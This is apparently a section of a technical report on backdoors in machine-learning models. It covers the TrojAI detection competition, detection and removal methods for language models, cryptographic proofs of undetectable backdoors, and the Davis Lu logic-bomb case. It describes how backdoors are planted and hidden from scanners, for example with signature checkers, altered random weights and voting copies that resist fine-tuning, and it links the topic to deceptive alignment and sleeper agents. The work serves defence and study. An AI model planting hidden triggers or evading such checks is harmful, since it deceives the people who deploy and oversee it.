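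The programme assumed that the buyer receives a finished model from an outside supplier. The buyer has the weights but did not see the training and cannot inspect the training data, so the teams worked mainly on checking the model itself.

### Hidden test models and a public leaderboard

The test team, which included NIST, built 19,264 models for the competition. The smallest were malware detectors with a few small layers, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each round covered one task and had a training set of models that NIST published with the answers, a hidden test set and, in most rounds, a second hidden set. The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 models in the training set and 100 in each hidden set.

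The teams sent their detection programs to NIST, which ran them on the hidden models using isolated machines without internet access, and the scores went on a public leaderboard. The teams never received the hidden models because IARPA wanted detectors that worked without a person's help, and researchers who had the models could have examined suspicious ones themselves. A team could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours, so it could slowly tune its program to the test set by trial and error. NIST used the second hidden set to check for this.

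Later rounds had fewer training models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored. This was more realistic, because a buyer would rarely have hundreds of known examples.

The test team also had to make sure the clean models were well trained, because a badly trained model that keeps confusing two road signs looks much like a backdoored one. Even a good model has adversarial examples. The team therefore required high accuracy and trained many models to resist adversarial examples, but false alarms remained a major problem.

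At first, TrojAI mainly scored detectors by cross-entropy, the loss from the first section, using the probability they gave that each model had a backdoor. A detector that always answers 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. For a clean model, answering 0.9 gives a loss of 2.3 and answering 0.999 gives 6.9, although both answers wrongly flag the model as backdoored. In the August 2020 round, one team's detector had an average loss of 6.19, far worse than always answering 0.5. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities and spent a lot of time adjusting their detectors' answers.

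The programme later switched to the area under the curve (AUC), the measure Anthropic used for its probe. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a detector that scores every backdoored model above every clean one gets 1. The detector with a loss of 6.19 had an AUC of 0.71, so it ranked the models better than chance, but its probabilities were much too close to 0 or 1.

### From coloured shapes to phrases

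In the first rounds, the models classified invented traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, and the usual trigger was a coloured polygon. A global trigger made the model label any sign as the target class. Other triggers worked only on one class, in one colour, or at a certain place on the sign, such as the bottom left. To teach a model such a condition, the test team also put the polygon on signs that did not meet the condition and kept their correct labels. These examples served the same purpose as the near misses in the training data for language-model backdoors. One model could contain up to four triggers.

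Some triggers were filters, such as a sepia tint, which the test team applied to whole images and called "Instagram triggers". These were hard to detect for scanners such as Neural Cleanse, which look for a small patch.

Object detectors allowed new kinds of harm, because a trigger could move a bounding box, add a false one or delete a real one. In one test image, the detector found every zebra except the one with the trigger on it. TrojAI's documentation also describes a model that played a boxing video game and was trained to take punches instead of landing them when the trigger appeared.

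Another game used a trigger that could occur naturally. The player had to get across a grid with randomly placed squares of lava, and the trigger was five lava squares in the shape of a cross. When the cross appeared, the backdoored model headed for the lava. An attacker could use a trigger like this without tampering with the model's input, since the pattern is part of the scene.

For text, the triggers were words or short phrases. Random words rarely appear by accident, but a reader may notice them. A common idiom looks natural, but an innocent user may type it and set off the backdoor.

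### Why a model could complete "mercury laboratory thermometer"

One trigger in the first language-model round was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". When a tester gave the backdoored model the word "mercury", it continued with "laboratory thermometer". Fine-tuning on poisoned text had taught the model to predict the trigger as well as the response. The three words rarely appear together in ordinary text, which made the continuation suspicious.

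A defender can exploit this without knowing the trigger, by giving the model many different openings and looking for continuations that are far too certain. A team at the research institute SRI turned the idea into a score. For a first piece of text x and a second piece y, it is:

score = P(x, y) × log [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

The fraction measures how many times more often the model would produce the two pieces together than they would occur together by chance. If y has a probability of 1 in 10,000 overall but 9 in 10 after x, the fraction is 9,000. The method reached an AUC of 1.00 in this round.

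The Purdue team's scanner, BAIT, searches for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. Once a backdoored model has produced the first token of a fixed response, it tends to produce the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT takes a set of ordinary prompts, adds the same token to the end of each, and checks whether the model strongly favours the same continuation, token by token, after all of them. It repeats this for every token in the vocabulary and reports a backdoor if one of the resulting sequences is likely enough.

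BAIT also had an AUC of 1.00 in this round. In the team's own tests on 125 language models, its AUC averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task. Some of these models had the two-part triggers of Huang and colleagues. A two-part trigger is harder to search for, but that doesn't affect a scanner that looks only for the response.

The test team then made the response harder to find. In a later design, the trigger was still a fixed phrase, but the backdoored model answered the user's question correctly and then added an advertisement for a made-up product. The advertisement changed to suit the question, so a scanner like BAIT had no fixed sequence of tokens to follow.

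### Weight analysis: statistics instead of inputs

The teams developed two general methods of detection. One, weight analysis, examines a model's stored numbers without running the model. The defender collects models known to be clean or backdoored and computes statistics for each layer, such as the smallest, largest and average weight, the spread, and the singular values, which describe the structure of a table of weights. The defender then trains an ordinary classifier to learn which statistics go with a backdoor. To check a new model, the defender computes the same statistics and gives them to the classifier.

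This is fast once the classifier exists. In the round on PDF malware detectors, a team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) needed about ten minutes for all the models and reached an AUC of 0.99.

Researchers at the University of California San Diego explain one way a backdoor can show up in the weights. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights for each label, which it multiplies by features that are usually zero or positive. A global trigger has to make the model choose the target label for pictures of every class, so that label's row tends to have unusually large positive weights. A defender can add up each row and test whether one total is an outlier.

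Comparing individual weights is harder, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections moves many weights but doesn't change the model's answers. An attacker could do this on purpose, and neuron order also differs between models that start training from different random weights. One remedy is to sort the weights in each layer by size before comparing them. For small digit classifiers trained from scratch, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87.

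However, for one type of traffic-sign classifier in the September 2022 round, sorting the weights lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80. The models in this group came from the same pretrained network, so their weights were already in matching positions, and sorting removed that information. Weight analysis generally works best when many models share an origin, because the defender can look at what fine-tuning changed.

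Weight analysis works less well on large models. An attacker has to change some weights a lot to backdoor a small network, but can get the same effect in a large one through many tiny changes. A large model also has far more statistics to compare, and there are usually few example models to learn from. The first language-model round had only 12 for training. Reese and colleagues caution that the models they compared differed in more than size, and that some network designs may hide backdoors better than others.

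Even a correct result from weight analysis gives the buyer only a probability that the model has a backdoor. It doesn't show what the trigger is or what the backdoor does.

### Trigger inversion: searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion can provide that evidence. Neural Cleanse is an early example, and later scanners extend its search beyond patches and image labels. The defender picks an outcome an attacker might want, and the program searches for a change to some clean inputs that produces it. The program adjusts the change gradually, penalizing versions that don't look like a plausible trigger. It then tests the change on other inputs to determine whether it works too well to be an accident.

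The search is slow mainly because the defender has to repeat it for every possible target. The Purdue team's K-Arm scanner reduces this work by searching briefly for one label at a time and returning mostly to labels whose trigger is small or shrinking quickly. It sometimes picks another label at random, in case the real target's trigger shrinks slowly at first. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier scanners.

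The problem is worse for object detectors because they evaluate many boxes in every image. Existing scanners took 50 hours per model on average, but the August 2022 round allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, also from Purdue, starts with all the boxes but soon focuses on those where the detector's confidence in the target label is rising. It finished in a few hundred seconds.

Text needs a different kind of search because a program can't change a word gradually, as it can the brightness of a pixel. The PICCOLO scanner replaces the unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of three words, the list might be 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the model would receive a mixture of the three words in those proportions. The scanner can then adjust the probabilities gradually. It doesn't have to recover the whole phrase, because a further test checks whether the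 model is unusually sensitive to any of the likely words. PICCOLO had an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models.

The table shows the best AUC for each method in selected rounds. The comparison is rough because different teams produced the scores.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Traffic signs, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
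| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

The two object-detection rounds show that weight analysis depends on the models being similar. In August 2022, all the models used one dataset and one of two network designs, so a classifier could learn what a normal model looked like. In February 2023, the datasets and designs varied, and the score for weight analysis fell much further than the score for trigger inversion.

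Trigger inversion relies on the trigger being small and always looking much the same, and it works less well if several triggers lead to one target. A language model with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has 27 trillion possible three-token triggers, and a trigger can also be a topic with no fixed wording. Attackers can adapt to the method too. Researchers in the programme designed GRASP, a way of training a backdoor so that the usual step-by-step search misses the trigger.

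Neither method was easy to adapt from one kind of model to another. The overall idea stayed the same, but the teams had to do a lot of new work for each domain, as the differences between ODSCAN and PICCOLO suggest.

Combining detectors from different teams improved the results. For the December 2020 round, the test team fed the outputs of 17 detectors from three teams into one classifier, which had a cross-entropy of 0.148. Versions that used only one team's detectors were at least 0.08 worse. Five well-chosen detectors did almost as well as all 17, with a cross-entropy of 0.149.

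### Natural trojans

A model can also learn a harmful shortcut without an attacker, as in the scratched lens example in the first section. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans". One chapter of their report uses "natural vulnerabilities" instead, because "trojan" suggests that somebody intended harm.

That chapter gives the example of a model that sorts aerial photographs by type of building. Schools often have a football pitch and military bases seldom do, so the model may learn to associate pitches with schools. An army that knew this could disguise a base by building a pitch on it. The pitch would then work as a trigger, even though nobody had tampered with the training. Scanning only the finished model cannot show whether such a link came from an attacker or from a careless choice of photographs, and the error is the same for the user either way.

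The test team looked for signs of this problem in clean models that at least half of the teams had misjudged, which made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in most rounds. The misjudged models had often, though not in every round, received more training against adversarial examples than other clean models. The test team had used that training to make the models more robust, and it may have made some of them look more suspicious, but the evidence is only a correlation.

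In another test, the researchers searched for patches that made the September 2022 traffic-sign models give a wrong label. As in the EX-RAY tests, large patches usually worked on both clean and backdoored models. The researchers also searched for small patches on the sign, the same size as the planted triggers. In backdoored models, this search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. The planted triggers worked almost every time, but no other small patch worked more than 80% of the time. A scanner can therefore treat a small patch with a high success rate as evidence of an attack. However, the experiment covered only one kind of trigger, and an attacker could choose a trigger that works less often.

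The researchers also suggested a way to measure natural vulnerabilities. For photographs of one class, they compared the error rates with and without a certain property:

effect = P(error | class, property) − P(error | class, no property)

The researchers tried this on a model that classified satellite photographs into about 60 types of place with 67% accuracy. For military facilities, the error rate was very different for photographs taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. The difference was about 14 times its expected random variation. They had tried many time windows and picked the most extreme, which exaggerates such figures, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce one this large. But the method assumes that the time of day is unrelated to other properties of the photographs. If the morning photographs came mostly from one region, the region could be the cause instead.

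### Removing a backdoor without ruining the model

In its final year, TrojAI held rounds on removal. Large models are expensive, so an owner may not want to throw one away because of a backdoor. Theoretical work had also suggested that removal might be possible where reliable detection is not. The score for removal, called fidelity, multiplies two factors:

fidelity = (attack success rate before − after) / before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

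Suppose a repair lowers the attack success rate from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 85% to 80%. The first factor is 0.90, the second is 0.94, and the fidelity is their product, 0.85. A program that ruins the model's accuracy gets a low score even if it removes the backdoor. For clean models, the first factor is always 1.

Some methods retrain the model, such as selective amnesia, which one of the competing teams developed. It first trains the model on clean inputs with random labels until the model forgets both its proper task and the backdoor. The model then relearns the task from a small set of correctly labelled examples, which contain nothing that would bring the backdoor back. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger.

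The best reported result for images came from a method that did not change the model's weights. SRI trained a second network to compare the model's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures, and to correct it if necessary. The attack then succeeded only 7% of the time, and fidelity was 0.97, compared with 0.52 for deleting suspicious weights. But the backdoor is still in the model, so the protection works only while the second network runs alongside it.

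Results for language models were much worse. The table shows three entries from the leaderboard in late December 2024, with accuracy measured on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Entry | Attack success rate after repair | MMLU after repair | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fidelity | 66% | 58% | 0.52 |
| NIST's example program | 76% | 59% | 0.45 |
| Lowest attack success rate | 41% | 25% | 0.30 |

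The best entry was only slightly better than the example program that NIST gave teams as a template, and the attack still worked two-thirds of the time. The entry that weakened the backdoors most also lowered the models' MMLU scores to the level expected from guessing among four possible answers. Some of the 2026 methods in the previous section did far better, but the dummy backdoor of Iwahana and colleagues, for example, requires the defender to know what the attacker wants. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem because a repaired model may still contain part of the backdoor.

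### The verdict on language models, and Microsoft's scanner

The final report describes large language models as a "security crisis" and says that new kinds of attack make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Several teams achieved an AUC of 1.00 in the first language-model round, which seems to contradict this, but that round had only 12 test models, and its backdoors used fixed phrases and fixed responses.

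A further experiment suggests that detectors with perfect scores can still miss weak backdoors. The test team had excluded some language models from the round because their triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The team ran the four best detectors, all with an AUC of 1.00, on 12 of these models. The detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Detectors from an earlier round on question answering had detected weak backdoors much more reliably, with scores typically falling by less than 0.05. Missing weak backdoors is a serious problem because an attacker may need only one success, as in the agent attack of Hu and colleagues.

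How well a backdoor can be detected also depends on how the attacker trains it. Other TrojAI researchers trained linear probes, like those Anthropic used on its sleeper agents, to recognise when a backdoor was active. The probes' average AUC was 0.998 when the response always came straight after the trigger in the training data, but 0.865 when it came at a random point later. This supports Anthropic's warning that its probes may have worked so well because of how it had inserted the backdoors.

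On 4 February 2026, less than two weeks after the date on the final report, Microsoft announced a scanner for language models with public weights. Its paper, *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), covers backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents*. According to AI News, the scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the intended behaviour. It relies partly on the same leak as the mercury phrase. A backdoored model tends to memorise its poisoned examples, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text and searches that text for possible triggers.

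The scanner then tests how the model reacts to each candidate trigger. One warning sign is an unusual pattern of attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Another is that the output suddenly becomes much less random. Incomplete or slightly wrong versions of a trigger often work, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase. Microsoft tested it on models with about 270 million to 14 billion parameters and says it detects backdoors reliably with few false alarms, according to The Hacker News (2026).

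A small TrojAI study is consistent with the idea that looking at attention can help find backdoors. Two copies of Google's Gemma-2 model had different ordinary words as triggers, and each copy put more attention on its own trigger than the other copy or a clean model did. The study used only five prompts for each trigger.

Microsoft's result suggests that "obsolete" is too strong for backdoors with a fixed trigger and a predictable response, even in models larger than those in TrojAI. It does little to address the report's concern about subtler attacks. The scanner works best when the backdoor always produces the same output, so the invented advertisements would probably be harder to find. Researchers in the programme had also built backdoors triggered by a topic, such as computer science, which have no single phrase for a model to memorise. Backdoors made by editing neurons directly, as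 in Microsoft's Lazarus project, involve no poisoned examples that could leak. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so it can't check a model available only through an online service.

Reese and colleagues therefore advise organisations to combine several checks. They recommend verifying where data and models come from, having a dedicated team attack each model before it goes into a critical system, filtering the model's inputs, and monitoring it for unusual behaviour throughout its use.

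## Proofs about which backdoors can be detected

A detector's score in a competition like TrojAI depends on the backdoors it had to find, and a cleverer attacker might still defeat it. Cryptographers handle this kind of uncertainty by proving statements about every possible opponent. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proving that a dishonest training service can plant backdoors that no practical test will find, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

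In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any customer's loan approved by changing a few minor details in the application, such as the last digits of the requested amount. It could sell this service to customers.

The function t from the first section, which adds the trigger, now uses a secret key and may change each input differently. There is therefore no fixed trigger, such as a yellow square.

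### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares an honest training program with the attacker's program. An inspector receives a model from one of them and has to guess which. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient inspector can do noticeably better than guessing at random. Cryptographers call this computational indistinguishability. For an inspection program that either flags a model or passes it, the measure is:

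advantage = |P(flags a backdoored model) − P(flags a clean model)|

A program that flags 60% of backdoored models and 55% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.05, the difference between the two rates. The definition requires every efficient program to have a negligible advantage, one that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as n grows. The security parameter n sets the length of the key. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The definition doesn't cover programs that try every key, because a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to try.

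Goldwasser and colleagues consider two main kinds of inspector. A black-box inspector can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. A white-box inspector receives the complete model, including every weight.

### A signature as the trigger

The first theorem is that if one-way functions exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that a black-box inspector cannot detect. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes, as in Paul Christiano's RSA-2048 example, is a common candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

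The proof uses digital signatures. A signer uses a secret key to sign messages and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed messages.

The attacker adds a signature checker to an ordinary model. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker replaces the model's answer with the attacker's; otherwise, the model answers as usual. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, and the inspector cannot make one, so the backdoored model gives the same answer as the original on every input the inspector can try.

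Seeing the weights would not help the inspector activate the backdoor, because the model contains only the public key. Trigger inversion also fails, because finding a working trigger would require forging a signature. Even someone who has watched the attacker use the backdoor many times cannot use it on a new input. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

Backdoors made by ordinary training are much less specific to their original trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that other patterns also activate them.

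A white-box inspector, such as the customer in *BadNets* who specified the network's design, might still notice the checker, and the first theorem does not rule this out. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built an image classifier with a signature checker. They hid the message and signature in the least significant bits of the pixels and put the checker in a separate block beside the classifier. They also propose that a model's owner could activate the backdoor to prove that a stolen copy is theirs.

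Further training may not remove a backdoor like this. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can rebuild any network as three identical copies that vote on the answer. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy and cannot change the vote. Since no such change improves the result, training leaves the network as it was. However, a user who tried to fine-tune such a network would soon notice that it could not learn.

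### A backdoor in the random numbers

The second theorem gives the stronger, white-box guarantee, but for a particular kind of model, one that uses random Fourier features. An attacker can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in such a model if certain problems about lattices are hard even for quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and one of these problems is to estimate the shortest distance between two of its points.

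Such a model has two layers. The first contains random numbers that training never changes. Each feature has its own list of random weights g and a random shift b, and its value for an input x is:

feature = cos(2π(g · x + b))

The second layer multiplies each feature by a trained weight and adds the results. The model outputs "yes" if the sum is positive and "no" if it is negative.

The attacker chooses a secret key k and picks each g so that g · k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input moves every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign. For example, if g · x + b is 0.1, the feature is cos(2π × 0.1), or about 0.81. If g · k is 3.5, adding k changes the feature to cos(2π × 3.6), or about −0.81. All the features change sign, so their sum does too, and a rejected loan is approved.

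The altered lists look like ordinary random numbers to an efficient inspector. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a program that could tell the two apart could also solve the lattice problems. The attacker does everything else honestly, using the customer's own data and training program. Proof that the company ran the right program on the right data would therefore not protect the customer unless it also covered the source of the random numbers.

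They give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. It relies on a different assumption, that a faint pattern affecting only a few of many measurements is hard to find.

To use the Fourier backdoor, the attacker adds the same key to every input, so anyone who has both the original and changed versions of one input can subtract one from the other to get the key and use the backdoor too. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report a more basic weakness, which is that by their measure of a backdoor's strength, an efficient attacker without the key can do better than the one who has it. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives its owner no special power over the model.

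### Which models the stronger theorem covers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box results of 2022 apply only to networks with one hidden layer whose weights come from a known random distribution. It extends the ReLU approach to trained classifiers with many layers, but needs further assumptions. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the 2022 paper left the question open for models in general.

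Other researchers have used indistinguishability obfuscation to hide backdoors in neural networks and language models. This technique scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent versions it came from. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, these constructions are far from practical. Even the honest models must contain scrambled programs, so the proofs do not cover models trained in the usual way.

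Bogdanov and colleagues' own theorem covers deep networks that meet three conditions: the first layer is a fixed random table that compresses n input numbers into m, the remaining layers never stretch or shrink distances very much, and the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. The attacker hides a key z such that any input x and the altered input x + z produce nearly the same output. In a system that compares images, this could produce a false match between two different images.

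Their guarantee also holds against an inspector with unlimited computing time, whose advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a layer that compressed a million numbers into 100, that would be about 0.01. The inspector could find a working key by brute force, but clean models of this kind also have such keys, so finding one would not show that a model had been backdoored. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can find any of these keys.

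### Why a composite trigger is a different case

These theorems show that undetectable backdoors exist, but not that any particular backdoor is undetectable, even if several scanners have missed it. Neural Cleanse and ABS failed on the composite backdoors of Lin and colleagues, but the formal definition requires every efficient inspector to fail. EX-RAY flagged all five composite models in its test and four of the 20 clean ones, an advantage of 0.8, which is far from negligible, although the sample is small.

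A composite trigger also lacks the secret that the proofs rely on. Testing every pair of people in the face-recognition model would be slow and would need a suitable mixer. The search would still count as efficient in the formal sense, because the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of people, whereas the number of possible signature keys doubles with every added bit.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a general reason why poisoned labels cannot hide a trigger in this way. Suppose the attacker's rule for deciding which inputs contain the trigger influences training only through the examples' labels. To install the backdoor, training has to learn the rule from those labelled examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises the trigger about as well as the attacker's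 does.

By this argument, if V is easy to learn, the defender can learn it too, and if V is too hard for any efficient program to learn, poisoning cannot teach it to the model. The composite attack seems to fall under the first case, since the model learns the combination from labelled pictures.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

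This argument does not apply to the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because those are inserted through added parts or altered random numbers. Kaneko's result also covers only reconstructing the trigger rule from examples, and someone who has just downloaded a model usually has no such examples. It does not address whether anyone could detect the backdoor without them.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that universal detection is impossible without some knowledge of the attacker, except in very small cases. They add that detectors can still work in specific situations, which fits TrojAI's experience with scanners designed for one kind of model at a time.

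### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which people do without checking for germs and which does no harm if their hands are already clean. The paper credits the comparison to Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper.

The 2022 paper had already proposed one such treatment. The user adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers, which cancels the effect of small changes. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change, and too much noise makes the model useless. An attacker can also corrupt the model's answers for all inputs close to a chosen one, which makes the average wrong too.

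Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this problem by asking the model about inputs that are not close to the suspicious one. They start from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and is wrong on a random 15% of questions. To compute 7 + 5 safely, the user picks a random number, such as 40, and asks P for 7 + 40 and 5 − 40. P answers 47 and 65, and the user then asks it to add those, which gives 12. The user never asks for 7 + 5 directly, so an error planted there has no effect. Each attempt uses three questions and goes wrong less than half the time, so repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

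The same idea works for a model that predicts a number, if the true relationship is close to a straight line. Suppose the correct rule is y = 2x + 1 and the attacker has made the model answer 100 for x = 1. The user asks about x = 2 and x = 4, gets 5 and 9, and extends the line through them to x = 1, which gives the correct answer, 3. With many input variables, the method picks random pairs of points that lie on a line with the input and takes the median of the results. It needs no correctly labelled examples, and the number of questions does not depend on the number of variables. However, small errors in the model grow roughly in proportion to the number of variables, so with 100 variables the model has to be very accurate on ordinary inputs for the corrected answer to be useful.

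Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove a similar result for relationships close to a polynomial. They can also produce an entire clean model for functions that are sums of a few terms with large weights, a class that includes shallow decision trees. An attacker who keeps the model accurate on most inputs cannot hide those terms, so the defender can find them by querying the model. The defender then estimates their weights from clean examples, so the attacker's choices do not affect the resulting model.

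These guarantees hold however the attacker built the model, provided it is accurate on average, which the user can check with a modest number of labelled examples. They also require the data to follow one of these simple patterns, and nobody has shown that photographs of faces or ordinary text do. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work for real systems.

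### A game between attacker and defender

A defender can also wait until a suspicious input arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this situation as a game. It uses functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a class of likely inputs, with their probabilities, and an original function f.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs, x∗, as the trigger.
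3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f∗ that gives a different answer from f on x∗, but differs from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f∗ with x∗, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which.

A family of functions is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defence wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The defender sees the function's full description but does not get the original for comparison.

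The random trigger is essential. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x∗, they could start with a function that already gave an odd answer there and "backdoor" it by changing that answer to a normal one. The defender could not then tell which of the two functions was the original.

With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the family's VC dimension d, which measures how flexible its functions are. It is the largest number of inputs for which the family contains a function for every possible pattern of yes and no answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/d, but not otherwise.

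The defender wins by learning a replacement for the suspicious function. They label random inputs with the function's own answers and use these to predict the answer for the input in question. They repeat this with new samples and report a backdoor if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer. Each sample must be small enough that it probably misses the inputs the attacker changed, but large enough for accurate predictions. If d is 100 and ε is one in 10 million, a sample of about 2 million inputs has at most a 20% chance of including a changed one, and predictions from unchanged inputs are wrong at most one time in 20,000.

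This method can take far too long to run, so Christiano and colleagues also considered efficient defenders. If an efficient program can learn a family of functions from examples, an efficient defence exists for that family. The reverse is not always true, so defence can be easier than learning.

In a decision tree, the defender can usually detect a backdoor by counting the yes-or-no questions the tree asks about an input before it reaches an end point, or leaf, with an answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after 30 questions receives only about one input in a billion. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, all the leaves at least that deep together receive at most about one input in a million. To change the answer for x∗ and almost nothing else, the attacker normally has to put x∗ in a very deep leaf. The defender can therefore reject any input that takes too many questions, without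 learning anything about the rest of the tree.

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for every function that a reasonably small circuit can compute. The attacker can change the answer for one input and scramble the program so that the defender cannot detect the change, even when given that input. Christiano and colleagues do not expect ordinary training to produce this exact construction, but they think a trained network could be hard to interpret in a less formal sense. They leave open whether efficient defence is possible for shallow circuits, which lie between these two cases.

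The composite attack does not fit the rules of the game because Lin and colleagues chose their trigger themselves. Some of their triggers are also common. A person under an umbrella appeared in roughly one in 140 of the COCO photographs, and large neural networks have VC dimensions far above 140, so the general guarantee would not apply.

Christiano and colleagues were mainly interested in deceptive alignment, a possibility Hubinger's team imitated with its sleeper agents. They acknowledge that the trigger would not be chosen at random in that case either, since the behaviour would arise from the training itself. Learning a replacement model might then reproduce the problem. They have more hope for defences that examine how a model reached its answer, as counting the questions in a decision tree does.

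## Logic bombs: the software original, the 2017 attack and the comparison

A logic bomb is hidden in a program's source code and does harm once a set condition holds. Source code sets out every step that leads to the program's answer, as a decision tree does. Researchers have applied the term "logic bomb" to machine learning since at least 2017, but the comparison fits some backdoors better than others.

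### The Davis Lu case

Davis Lu was a software developer for a company in Beachwood, Ohio, from November 2007 to October 2019. The US Justice Department did not name the company, but The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025), citing the local news site Cleveland.com, identifies it as Eaton Corporation, a power-management business.

After a reorganisation in 2018 reduced Lu's responsibilities and his access to company systems, he began to sabotage those systems. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Formerly Employed by Ohio Company Convicted of Damaging Source Code*, some of the code he had put on the network by 4 August 2019 crashed servers by starting new threads, which are parallel tasks within a program, without ending the old ones. He also deleted colleagues' profile files.

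Another piece of code checked whether Lu's account was enabled in Active Directory, the company's central list of user accounts. It would do nothing until the company disabled the account, then lock out every user. Lu named the code "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", and prosecutors called it a "kill switch".

The bomb went off on 9 September 2019 and affected thousands of users around the world. The company triggered it by taking a normal security precaution, though the official accounts differ slightly on what happened that day. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code* reports that the company dismissed Lu and disabled his credentials. The department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* reports that the company placed him on leave and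 asked for his laptop. Leave is more consistent with his employment ending in October.

Lu deleted encrypted data on the day he had to return the laptop. Investigators found that he had searched online for ways to gain higher privileges, hide running programs and delete files quickly. The company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In March 2025, a jury convicted Lu of intentionally damaging protected computers, an offense that carries a maximum of ten years in prison. In August, a judge sentenced him to four years, followed by three years of supervised release, and left the amount of restitution to be decided later.

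### Carrier, condition and payload

A logic bomb has a carrier, a condition and a payload. The carrier is the legitimate software or system that hides the harmful code and gives it the access it needs. In Lu's attack, the carrier was his employer's network, the condition was the disabling of his account, and the payload was the lockout. His endless threads also had a carrier and a payload, but they were plain sabotage rather than a logic bomb because they crashed servers while he still worked there and did not depend on the state of his account.

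A logic bomb triggered by a date is called a time bomb. *TriggerScope* (Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical navigation app for soldiers that finds the shortest route until a certain day and a long one afterwards. The paper also examines a real Android app, nicknamed "Holy Colbert", that sent spam to everyone in the phone's contact list if the date was 21 May 2011. The year trigger in *Sleeper Agents* is also a time bomb, but the model gets the date from its prompt.

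Samhi and Bartel (2021), in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*, found a second bomb in the same app. This bomb deleted data if the date condition held and the phone received a text message matching "health". That is an AND condition, like the composite trigger of Lin and colleagues.

Some logic bombs need a signal from the attacker, whereas Lu had to do nothing more once his code was in place. RCSAndroid, a spying program that the company HackingTeam sold to police forces and governments, checked incoming text messages for particular senders and contents. Its operator could send a text message to make it collect private conversations, the phone's location or live phone calls.

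### Finding the condition by reading the code

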